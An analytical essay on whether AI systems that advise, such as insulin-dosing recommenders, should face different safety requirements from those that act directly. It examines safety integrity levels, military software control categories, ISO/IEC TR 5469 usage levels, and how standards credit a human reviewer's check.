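# Should AI Systems That Advise Be Governed Differently from Those That Act?

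## Advice, action and the idea of a safety integrity level

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in a hospital may calculate an insulin dose and show it on a screen for a nurse to enter into an infusion pump. Another may calculate the same dose and set the pump itself. The first is an advisory system, whose output takes effect only after a person or another system decides to carry it out. The second is an acting system, whose output directly changes equipment, data, money or other systems. Engineers also call acting systems "actuating".

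Safety engineers have often asked less of advisory systems because a person can refuse bad advice. That reason looks weaker if a nurse enters the recommended dose every time. The patient then receives the same dose as from a system that sets it directly, and a wrong dose does the same harm. The only difference is that the nurse could have refused.

Some hospital trials have come close to this situation. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that proposed insulin doses for the next 24 hours to physicians treating type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. The physicians reviewed the proposals on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* (Boughton, Bally and colleagues, 2019) studied a system that acts, comparing fully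 closed-loop delivery with conventional insulin injections.

A figure like 98.9% is an unchanged-execution rate, the share of recommendations that people carry out exactly as given. It does not show that the physicians had stopped checking. Their patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 73.6% for patients whose doses senior physicians set unaided, so most of the advice was presumably worth following. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and the reviewer changes ten. The reviewer catches every error if those are the ten wrong ones, but if they are ten good ones, every error reaches a patient. The unchanged-execution rate is 99% either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires the miss rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer lets through.

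### Functional safety and the rotating blade

Engineers already have a vocabulary for describing how reliable a system must be when people could get hurt. It comes mainly from IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) that applies across industries. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. For example, a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before the windings overheat provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it doesn't count as functional safety because it doesn't respond to inputs.

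A hazard, in the standard's terms, is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide shows how engineers get from a hazard to a requirement with the example of a machine whose rotating blade sits behind a hinged cover. Workers lift the cover to clean the blade, and an interlock then cuts the power and applies a brake. Two analyses settle what the interlock has to achieve:

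- The hazard analysis establishes what must happen. Once the cover has risen 5 mm, the blade must stop within one second. This is the safety function, a specific job that a system must do to keep a named hazard at an accepted level of risk.
- The risk assessment establishes how reliably it must happen. The answer depends on how bad the injury could be (a bruise, or the loss of a hand) and on how often workers lift the cover, which might be many times a day or less than once a month.

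In the example, the risk assessment leads to a safety integrity level (SIL) of 2. SILs grade how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The level applies to the whole function, so the switch, circuit, motor and brake must achieve it together.

The example involves no advice. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) points out that the standard treats every system as a control system, in which a controller sends signals that make the equipment under control behave as desired. An advisory system sends no signals to equipment, so it fits this scheme only if the analyst counts the person who follows the advice as a link between the system and the equipment.

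A small change to the machine shows why an analyst might do so. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the interlock with a lamp that goes dark when the blade has stopped. The lamp only gives information, but a cleaner who always reaches in when it goes dark can lose a hand because of a burnt-out bulb as easily as a failed brake. The lamp matters much less if the cleaner can see whether the blade is turning. If the housing hides the blade, the cleaner's freedom to keep the hand out gives very little protection. IEC draws the boundary of a safety-related system widely enough to include the cleaner. The system runs from the sensor to the final actuator, "including any critical actions of a human operator", and the guide's examples include decision support tools whose errors affect safety.

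### The four levels in numbers

For protective functions that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, engineers express the SIL as a range for the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails when needed. IEC (2003), the related standard for the process industries, pairs each range with the factor by which the function must reduce the risk.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
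|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Each level allows a tenth as many failures as the level below it. The numbers do not cover every cause of failure. IEC notes that engineers can assess many systematic causes, such as design errors, only qualitatively.

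IEC 61508 uses a separate scale, based on dangerous failures per hour, for functions that operate continuously or are called on more than once a year. SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

The choice of scale matters a good deal for advice, because people consult an advisory system far more often than a plant needs an emergency shutdown. Suppose a dosing system makes a recommendation every two hours and one in a hundred is dangerously wrong. Measured per recommendation, that failure rate would be at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But at twelve recommendations a day, the system makes a dangerous one about every eight days, which is 500 times the hourly limit for SIL 1. This rate includes errors that someone might catch by checking the dose.

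IEC 61508 also has a lower limit. It does not apply if a single system can provide all the safety functions that a hazard calls for and the integrity required is below SIL 1. A system judged to need no SIL can therefore fall outside the standard.

### AI agents, tool calls and permissions

Besides answering questions, many AI models now work as agents, which means they pursue a task over several steps by calling software tools. A tool call is a request to another program, for example to read a laboratory result, write to a patient's record or send a payment. Whoever deploys the agent sets its permissions, which determine which calls it may make and under what conditions. A permission tier is a group of tool calls under the same rule, for example that the agent may make them freely, needs human approval or may not make them at all.

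The same model can advise or act, depending on what receives its output. If a model recommends three units of insulin per hour, it advises when the software shows the recommendation to a nurse and acts when the software sends the number to the pump. The model is unchanged, so it makes the same mistakes at the same rate in both cases. An agent may also do both within one task, such as when it can read the patient's record freely but needs a nurse's approval to change the pump.

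Insulin research shows that the same type of algorithm can be used either to advise or to act. Several hospital systems use model predictive control, which forecasts a patient's glucose and uses the forecast to calculate the dose. In *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*, such an algorithm ran on a laptop in an automated system with a glucose sensor and two syringe pumps. In *Feasibility of automated insulin delivery guided by continuous glucose monitoring*, a study of preterm infants, a nurse typed the sensor readings into the laptop every 15 minutes and adjusted the pumps as the algorithm directed. The researchers also called this arrangement closed-loop, although the nurse made every change.

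Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, studied a commercial device that falls between these arrangements. A nurse measures the patient's glucose and enters the value, and the device proposes an insulin rate. Once the nurse confirms the rate, the device sets the pump automatically. By the definitions above this is an advisory system, but it would be an acting one if the nurse did not have to press a button to confirm the rate.

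### The person as a safeguard

There are good reasons for the traditional view that a person who can override a system is a safeguard, and so the system needs less assurance. An advisory system causes harm only if it makes a wrong recommendation and a person lets it through. If the system errs once in 100 recommendations and the person misses one error in ten, only one recommendation in 1,000 is both wrong and carried out. An advisory system could then make ten times as many errors as an acting one and present the same risk, although how much credit a human check deserves depends on the method for assigning the SIL. The person may also have information that the system lacks, such as that a patient looks unwell or is about to stop eating. And if the advisory system breaks down, a competent person is already at the bedside and can do the job without it.

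The nurses in Amrein and colleagues' study overruled 59 of 3,285 recommendations. In 54 of those cases they lowered the dose, which is the cautious choice when the immediate danger is too much insulin. Sometimes they gave no reason beyond feeling uneasy with the proposed rate. The researchers concluded that the option to overrule may be crucial to using the device well.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) state the traditional view of assistance systems: "normally no SIL if a human can always override the system". They expect that a SIL would be necessary for autonomous driving and for nursing robots that give medicine. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

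Braband and Schäbe require engineers to carry out a hazard and risk analysis in every case, even if it only shows that the system needs no safety integrity level (SIL). The analysis treats the system as a black box, so the SIL depends mainly on the consequences of failure and on whatever else could reduce the risk, whether or not the box contains AI. For face recognition, they say the need for a SIL depends on what happens with the result. The same test seems to apply to advice, so if staff routinely give the recommended dose unchanged, the analysis should take that into account.

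A person "can always override" a system only if they have enough time, some independent sign that the advice is wrong, and the authority to refuse it. Even then they may not do it. When the glucose of one patient followed by Amrein and colleagues was 6.5 mmol/L, the device advised keeping the insulin rate unchanged and measuring again after four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and measured after 90 minutes. Glucose had dropped to 4.5, but the nurse did not enter the value, and the insulin continued at the same rate. At four hours glucose was 2.1, which the researchers classed as severe hypoglycaemia. They blamed mainly the long interval that the device had suggested. This was the only severe episode among 40 patients, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen, but the harm occurred even though the nurse had the time, the warning sign and the means to override the device.

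Braband and Schäbe require more of automatic safeguards than of human ones. They would allow AI to be used without an extensive safety assessment only if it has no bearing on safety, or if a separate, simpler system with the necessary SIL checks its decisions and blocks the dangerous ones. Where an AI system does need a SIL, they count its errors towards the permitted failures. At SIL 1, for example, they would divide the allowance of 0.1 into 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm. A nurse who reviews insulin doses does the same job as the automatic checker, yet they set no failure probability for the human override. To be consistent, they would seem to need one, or at least some evidence of how often the nurse misses a dangerous dose.

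The next edition of IEC 61508 may not supply it. Voting on the third edition of the standard's first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. IEC (2026) lists clarifications on AI and human factors among the changes, but limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. BSI, the British standards body, states on its page for the draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but that the draft does not consider the resulting human factor requirements in detail.

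Two questions remain, and they may well have different answers. The first is whether the distinction between advising and acting tracks risk. This is a factual question, and the answer depends on how often the advice is wrong, how often reviewers miss the errors, and whether they have the time and means to notice them. The second is whether rules should use the distinction. Regulators might keep it even if it tracks risk only roughly, because an inspector can see from a system's connections whether it acts, whereas measuring how often reviewers miss errors takes an experiment. But a developer could escape the stricter requirements by adding a confirmation button that users always press, so regulators might instead drop the distinction even if it tracks risk fairly well on average.

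## What safety standards say about systems that only inform

Engineers were writing standards for gauges, warning lights and decision support tools long before AI models gave advice. Those standards tend to require strict assurance when no person or other safeguard could notice an error and stop it in time. They rarely draw the line exactly between advising and acting.

### Advice under IEC 61508

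IEC 61508 also covers systems that only give advice. IEC's 2004 guide lists decision support tools, a crane's safe load indicator and a car's indicator lights as safety-related systems, alongside emergency shutdown systems and fly-by-wire aircraft controls. A simple load indicator only shows the crane driver how close the load is to the limit, and the driver decides whether to lift.

Part 4 of the standard, which contains the definitions, allows engineers to count a person as part of a safety-related system. IEC included this in the final draft of 1997, as note 5 to the definition of a safety-related system (3.4.1). The person might act on information from a programmable device, like a crane driver who stops lifting when the indicator turns red, or act through the device, like an operator who shuts down a plant from a touchscreen.

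But the definition covers only a "designated" system, meaning one that somebody has chosen to rely on to keep the equipment safe. IEC acknowledges that other systems may have safety functions too. If a hospital introduces a dosing screen as a convenience and never designates it as a safeguard, the screen may fall outside the definition even if nurses come to depend on it.

Even a designated system has no SIL of its own. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) quotes a note from the 2010 edition that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". So it makes little sense to ask what SIL an AI model needs before settling which safety function it serves and who carries out its advice. If a manufacturer runs the advice on the same computer as a shutdown function, IEC holds the entire system to the highest SIL that any of its functions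 needs, unless the two are sufficiently independent.

Fowler, an independent safety consultant, also distinguishes between a safety function that stops working, which brings back the original danger, and one that works wrongly, which can create a new danger. If a dosing screen goes blank, the nurse falls back on the hospital's usual method. If it shows ten units instead of one and the nurse enters ten, the patient is worse off than with no screen. A competent nurse is a good safeguard against a blank screen, but can protect the patient from a wrong number only by noticing the error.

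IEC gives engineers little help in judging how likely that is. Like the 2010 edition, the draft third edition largely leaves out human factors. An engineer can learn from either edition that the nurse may be part of the system, but not how to design the screen so that the nurse catches a wrong dose.

### The control categories of MIL-STD-882E

The US military grades advice more finely. Under the Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), engineers normally combine the severity of a mishap with its probability. For software they cannot rely on that alone, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Instead they combine severity with the degree of control the software has over the hardware.

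This reason for using control is weaker where people can check the advice afterwards. A hospital could count how many of 1,000 recommended doses were dangerous and how many of those the nurses caught.

There are five software control categories:

- Category 1 (autonomous): the software controls hardware that could cause harm, and there is no planned way to detect an error and intervene before the mishap.
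- Category 2 (semi-autonomous): the software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category also includes software that displays information on which an operator must immediately carry out a predetermined action to control a hazard.
- Category 3 (redundant fault tolerant): the software issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases, redundant and independent mechanisms protect against each hazardous condition.
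- Category 4 (influential): the software generates safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap.
- Category 5 (no safety impact): the software neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety-significant information.

Purely advisory software can therefore fall into category 2, 3 or 4. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the standard's software process, Smith (2012) explains that engineers start with an identified hazard and decide how much control the software has over it. They then combine this control category with the severity of the hazard to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the strictest. Because the work starts from a hazard, the same program can have different categories for different hazards. The category can also change with the setting, so if a hospital connects a dosing screen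 to the pump, engineers need to classify it again.

The Department of Defense classifies death and permanent total disability as "catastrophic," permanent partial disability as "critical," injuries that cause at least one lost day of work as "marginal," and anything less as "negligible."

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
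| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum work that engineers must do to find out how much the software adds to the risk. It is not a measure of risk. At index 4, they only have to do safety-specific testing. At index 3, the testing must be in depth, and they must also analyse the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

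The scheme classifies displays by whether an operator must act on them to avoid a mishap, even though displays move no hardware. Suppose a screen tells an operator to close a valve at once, and someone may die if the valve stays open. That screen belongs to category 2 and gets index 1, the same as software that operates the valve itself with no chance for anyone to intervene. A screen with information that the operator may take into account, but that nobody has to act on to avoid a mishap, belongs to category 4 and gets index 3 for the same severity.

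The definition of category 2 suggests why the Department treats the urgent instruction so strictly. The operator's action is fixed in advance, and the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, the definition leaves the operator no time to reconsider, so the operator's role is much like that of the brake in IEC's example of the rotating blade.

Even in category 4, the developer of the second screen can skip only the analysis of the design and code, and must still analyse the requirements and architecture and test in depth. If the developer doesn't do this required work, the programme manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal acceptance of a medium risk. At index 1, the manager would have the same choice, but the risk would be high.

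It is also doubtful whether advice about a lethal hazard can belong to category 4. The Department of Defense reserves the term "safety-critical" for hazards with catastrophic or critical consequences, and uses "safety-related" for marginal and negligible ones. Category 4 covers only information "of a safety-related nature". On a strict reading, the matrix's index of 3 for a catastrophic hazard in category 4 would never apply. An engineer who applied the definitions literally would use category 3, which requires independent protection.

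This requirement matters for the insulin device that Amrein and colleagues studied, which sets the pump once a nurse confirms the proposed rate. An overdose can kill, so the hazard is catastrophic. Category 3, which would give the device index 2, seems to cover commands that someone else must complete, but a confirmation button does not qualify by itself because the category also requires redundant sources of the safety-significant information and safeguards that can respond in time. A second glucose sensor and a pump that blocks extreme rates might meet these requirements. If the nurse sees only the proposed rate, the device does not seem to qualify for category 3, and its index is 1 whether it falls into category 1 or 2. On this reading, a developer could not avoid the strict requirements just by adding a button that users always press.

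The military categories depend on the protection available. How often nurses carry out the proposals unchanged does not measure that protection, so it does not affect the classification.

The Department of Defense also ranks ways of reducing risk, and puts those that depend on people last. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design to reduce the risk, then add protective features, then provide warnings, and finally use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. They should avoid relying on this last group alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A hospital would be relying on a procedure alone if its only protection against a wrong dose were an instruction to check every recommendation.

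The Department amended the standard in September 2023. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation from the Department's systems engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) say that this amendment, called Change 1, concerned civilian harm, and they mention no change to the software categories. A larger revision was uncertain when they spoke in October 2024. A technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but the options still included cancelling it or adopting standards from outside the government. The Air Force would draft a new version, MIL-STD-882F, only if the responsible working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved.

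### AI usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed AI in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers guidance, including an example classification of AI uses with six usage levels. This classification is the closest thing to an international scheme for AI in safety-related systems.

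| Usage level | Role of the AI | Automated decisions possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system in operation | Yes |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system in operation, for example for diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety-relevant system | Yes, by the function developed |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety-relevant system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | Not specified |
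| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Not specified |

The division between A1 and A2 resembles the one between acting and advising because it depends on whether automated decision-making is possible. A system whose advice people always follow therefore seems to count as A2 as long as a person formally decides. The military standard is more demanding on this point because it accounts for how much time and choice the operator has. But ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds that the evaluation of a diagnostic function can change if the function is critical to safety rather than one minor contributor among many.

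Whether a system is in A1 or A2 makes little difference. TR 5469 combines the usage levels with three classes of AI technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no known methods are sufficient. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III. For class II, TR 5469 gives the same entry at every level from A1 to C, "appropriate set of requirements", and does not indicate that the set should be lighter for A2. For class III, ISO and IEC know of no adequate methods at any of these levels.

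Much less is required at Level D, where the AI system is separate from the safety function. Existing standards are enough, whatever the class of the technology, and the model may even keep learning while in use. A developer therefore gains far more by showing that a system is separate in this way than by showing that it only advises.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this argument to an advisory system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread. Operators in a control room see the forecast with its margin of uncertainty and can take preventive measures. A separate, conventional shutdown system automatically stops the refuelling when hydrogen reaches about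 4% of the air, the level at which it can burn. The researchers assign the AI to level D because the shutdown does not depend on it.

A bad forecast cannot disable the shutdown, as they say, but level D requires that the AI have no impact on the safety function, and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". The forecast is meant to reduce that rate by prompting operators to act early. If it is falsely reassuring, they may wait, and the emergency shutdown would then be needed more often. False reassurance could well happen, since the average error of the concentration forecasts in Flehmig and colleagues' tests was nearly twice the precision of the sensors.

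Level C therefore seems to fit better. At that level the model could not keep learning in use, and if it belonged to class III, there would be no adequate methods for it. The military categories are also open to dispute, and two competent engineers could read the same definitions and ask for different amounts of work. An explosion can kill, which makes the forecast safety-critical information and suggests category 3. But the operators do not have to act to avoid a mishap as long as the shutdown works, which suggests category 4.

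According to TR 5469, a report from ISO and IEC, human oversight of an AI system sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can even add new risks. A supervisor's power to refuse can do harm as well as good, because the supervisor may overrule the system when it is right. In the report's example, an automated car slows down because of black ice. The driver, who has not noticed the ice and does not understand why the car has slowed, mistakenly takes over.

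One remedy in the report is to give the supervisor another system, such as a simulation of each decision's consequences. ISO and IEC place this aid at level C or D. That seems reasonable if the supervisor can recognise a dangerous decision without the simulation. But if the supervisor has no other way to recognise one, the simulation seems to be part of the safety function.

TR 5469 also offers no method for AI systems that contribute to safety only by informing their users. IEC 61508 gives three ways to reduce risk, in order of priority: a safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for end users. TR 5469 offers methods only for AI used in guards and protective devices. An AI system that only informs may still affect a protective device indirectly, as the hydrogen forecast does.

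### The revisions under way

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects for the specification's first part: AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI used to develop safety functions. TR 5469 covers the same three, so the specification may not fill the gap for information to end users.

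ISO/IEC TS 22440 is not finished. Comments and voting on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development later that year.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Part 3, on software, entered the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from the Albanian standards body. Voting on Parts 1 and 5 closed on 13 November. Part 5 contains example methods for determining SILs, including the risk graphs and protection layers in which a human check may receive credit. Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3*, an online catalogue entry, lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts as significant technical changes. The methods for deciding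 how much credit to give a nurse's review will therefore probably be much the same as in the 2010 edition.

In Part 1 of the new edition, IEC has added more detailed requirements on people's competence and on the independence of functional safety assurance activities. The independence requirements apply to the people who assess a system, not to the operator who reviews its output.

A change to the definition of human error may matter more for advice. IEC's 1997 draft defined it as an action or inaction that produces an unintended result. The February 2025 draft of Part 4 defines it as a discrepancy between what a person did or omitted and what was intended or required. Under the newer wording, a nurse who should have stopped a wrong dose but didn't has made an error even if the patient is unharmed. That failure would also count toward a miss rate. The final text may differ from the draft.

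### Showing that the safeguard works

MIL-STD-882E and TR 5469 rest on a similar idea, that software can be held to less strict requirements if something independent of it can detect its errors and stop them in time, or if nobody relies on its output for safety. Advisory software often meets one of these conditions, which helps explain why engineers came to require less of it. But having a person between the software and the equipment is not enough on its own to meet either condition.

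The standards' wording doesn't show how strictly engineers apply this test. The Department of Defense requires them to validate the effectiveness of every measure they choose to reduce a risk. If a system in service proves riskier than they thought, the responsible authority must formally accept the revised risk. Both rules would cover a nurse's check if engineers had counted it as a safeguard. However, engineers can validate a measure by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. They might therefore satisfy the requirement with a written argument that nurses review each dose, without ever testing whether nurses catch a wrong one.

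## How safety integrity levels are assigned and what a human check is worth

Engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) by comparing the risk of an accident without the safety function with the risk they will tolerate. The bigger the gap, the higher the SIL. IEC 61508 leaves the choice of method open. Baybutt writes in *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* that risk graphs are popular in Europe and layer of protection analysis is popular in the United States.

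Either method can lead to a lower SIL when a person can intervene before the system causes a hazard. But engineers based the usual credit for this on operators who respond to alarms, and reviewing AI recommendations is a rather different job.

### The risk graph

A risk graph is a decision tree. A team considers one hazard at a time, assumes that the safety function is missing or has failed, and chooses a class for each of four parameters:

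- Consequence: how badly people would be hurt.
- Exposure: how much of the time people are in the danger zone.
- Possibility of avoidance: whether people could still escape harm once the dangerous situation exists.
- Demand rate: how often the dangerous situation would arise without the safety function.

Part 5 of IEC 61508 includes an example graph for machinery that fits the rotating blade. Losing a hand is a serious permanent injury, the second of four consequence classes. If workers reach in often, and the blade would often still be turning without the interlock, exposure and demand rate are both in the highest class. If a worker could usually notice the moving blade in time, the team classes avoidance as "possible under certain conditions", and the graph leads to SIL 2. If the housing hides the blade, avoidance is "almost impossible" and the graph leads to SIL 3, so the worker's chance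 of pulling back lowers the required level by one.

For the worst accidents, in which several people could die, this example graph has no branch for avoidance, so the interlock would need the same SIL no matter how easily people could escape.

To choose the avoidance class, the team considers who supervises the process, how fast the danger develops, how easily people can recognise it, whether they can escape, and what experience there is with similar equipment. Baybutt objects that this reduces five factors to a choice between two extremes. Teams may disagree about cases in the middle. They may also count the same factor twice, for example by treating an attentive supervisor as a reason both that dangerous situations are rare and that people would escape them.

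For process plants, the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003) puts numbers on most of the classes:

| Parameter | Classes, from least to most dangerous |
|---|---|
| Consequence | Minor injury; 0.01 to 0.1 expected deaths; 0.1 to 1; more than 1 |
| Exposure | People present less than 10% of the time; people present more often |
| Avoidance | Three conditions all met; not all met |
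| Demand rate | Less than 0.1D a year; 0.1D to D; D to 10D |

Each company sets the number D so that the resulting SILs keep the risk within its own limits. IEC withdrew the original of this text, IEC (2003), in July 2016, but the edition that replaced it still contains the calibrated risk graph.

The three conditions for avoidance are strict. Something must alert the operator that the safety system has failed. There must be an independent way to shut down the process or let everyone escape. And the time between the alert and the accident must be more than an hour, or definitely long enough.

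Advice will often fail the first condition. A blank screen alerts operators that an advisory system has failed, but wrong advice does not, so assessors give no credit for the operators' ability to avoid the accident.

A person who reviews recommendations before anyone carries them out falls under a different parameter, the demand rate. Suppose an automatic checker behind the reviewer blocks dangerous settings. The checker then has to catch only the dangerous errors that the reviewer misses. Each class of demand rate covers a factor of ten, and moving down one class lowers the checker's required SIL by one. A reviewer who stops nine in ten dangerous errors therefore lowers the SIL by one, while a reviewer who stops only one in ten leaves it unchanged, unless the demand rate was just above the boundary between two classes.

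People can also raise the SIL. Operators tend to investigate when a process behaves oddly, so more of them may be in the danger zone during an accident than on a normal day. The British Standards Institution tells teams to allow for this when they estimate exposure.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) replaces the branches with multiplication. A team starts with one cause of an accident and estimates how many times a year it occurs. It then multiplies this frequency by the failure probability of each protection layer, a safeguard that can stop the accident by itself. If the result is higher than the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another safety function, and the team can calculate how reliable it has to be:

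permitted failure probability = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency with the existing layers

The British Standards Institution gives the example of a chemical reactor that can overheat if it loses cooling water. The pressure could then rupture a plastic column and release flammable vapour. The plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, and the team cautiously assumed once in ten, or 0.1 times a year. It counted the following protection:

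| Protection | Factor |
|---|---|
| Precautions against ignition | 0.1 |
| Control loop that shuts off the steam | 0.1 |
| Operator who responds to a low-flow alarm | 0.1 |
| Restricted access to the area | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |

The product is 0.0000001, or one accident in ten million years. The operator contributes as much to this figure as the control loop does.

Multiplying the factors makes sense only if the layers fail independently. If the same accident begins instead with a failure of the steam control loop, the team doesn't count the loop as protection, because it can't protect against its own failure, and the estimated frequency rises tenfold. The alarm counts in the first case partly because its signal goes to a different controller from the one that runs the loop.

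When a wrong AI recommendation is the cause, the same rule means that neither the AI system nor any safeguard that depends on its output counts as a layer. For example, the system would get no credit for warning operators about its own bad advice.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, call the independence rule "fundamental". Bridges and Dowell were among the method's originators. If the layers aren't independent, the three say, engineers have to use a fault tree or an event tree instead, which are diagrams that trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident. They also forbid counting the same work group twice in one scenario. If the operator who reviews an AI system's recommendations also responds to the pressure alarm, the team can take credit for only one of the two.

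In *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, Torres-Echeverria considers LOPA more rigorous than risk graphs, mainly because it leaves a record of every factor. But he also reports the criticism that LOPA's numbers may be educated guesses that give an illusion of accuracy. The operator factor is especially open to this criticism.

### What an operator's response is worth

The British Standards Institution lists 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm. The same table gives 0.01 to 0.0001 for trained people not under stress and 0.5 to 1 for people under stress. These figures span a factor of 10,000, so the result depends heavily on which description a team thinks fits.

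In practice, 0.1 is also the limit for ordinary arrangements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2 (2003)* (2008), which adopts IEC's guidance unchanged, allows a plant to claim up to a tenfold risk reduction from an alarm without applying the full standard for safety systems. The plant must document the necessary response, show that the operator has enough time to carry it out, and train the operator to do so. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the whole chain must meet the standard, including the sensor, the alarm, the human response and the equipment the operator uses.

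The British safety regulator, HSE, uses the same threshold. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* classes an alarm that reduces risk by up to ten times as a "low integrity" function. An alarm that reduces risk by more than that is a safety instrumented system that includes the operator. The guidance does not cover what reliability to assign to the operator, which leaves plants to justify the number themselves.

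A team also has to check what the 0.1 covers. In another example from the British Standards Institution, an alarm fails to sound one time in ten, and the operator fails to respond to it one time in ten. Both have to work, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so together they fail 19% of the time and reduce the risk about fivefold. The same calculation applies to a reviewer if the software sometimes carries out a recommendation without displaying it first.

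The most detailed conditions come from Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, where an IPL is an independent protection layer. They accept 0.1 on expert judgement alone if four conditions hold:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act.
- The operator has explicit criteria for when to respond and instructions for how.
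- The response does not depend on several people.
- The operator gets feedback on whether the action is working.

If any of these fails, the plant has to justify the figure by calculation or testing. A response that requires someone to diagnose a novel fault gets no credit, because Bridges and colleagues class it as "beyond LOPA".

Time matters so much because diagnosis is slow. Bridges and colleagues cite estimates that an operator in a nuclear control room has a 90% chance of making a correct diagnosis in ten minutes and a 99% chance in 40 minutes. An operator who reviews 100 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each.

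Their calculation starts from 0.0008, the lowest human error rate they consider possible, and multiplies it by factors for practice and working conditions. For an operator who practises the response *r* times a year, by drill or in earnest, the practice factor is:

(250/*r*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*r*/1000)²

With one practice a year, the factor is about 27.5, so the operator fails about 2.2% of the time in otherwise good conditions. A boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies that rate by five, to 11%. Bridges and colleagues give no credit for an operator whose error rate is above 10%, so this operator would not count as a safeguard. They devised the formula for alarm responses, and it may not apply exactly to other work, but reading through a long queue of mostly correct recommendations seems a lot like the boring task they describe.

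Testing is better than calculating, and Bridges and colleagues describe how three companies in Malaysia, Canada and the United States tested their operators' responses to alarms. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. In all 98 drills, which covered 12 different alarm responses, the operators responded correctly in the time allowed.

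No single response was drilled more than 12 times, which is too few to show that its failure rate is 10% or lower. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence, and it takes 29 to rule out a rate above 10%. If the responses are similar enough to pool, as the companies believed, the 98 drills together suggest a failure rate of at most about 3%. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the rate found in drills because a real emergency is more stressful, which would raise that limit to about 6%, still below 10%.

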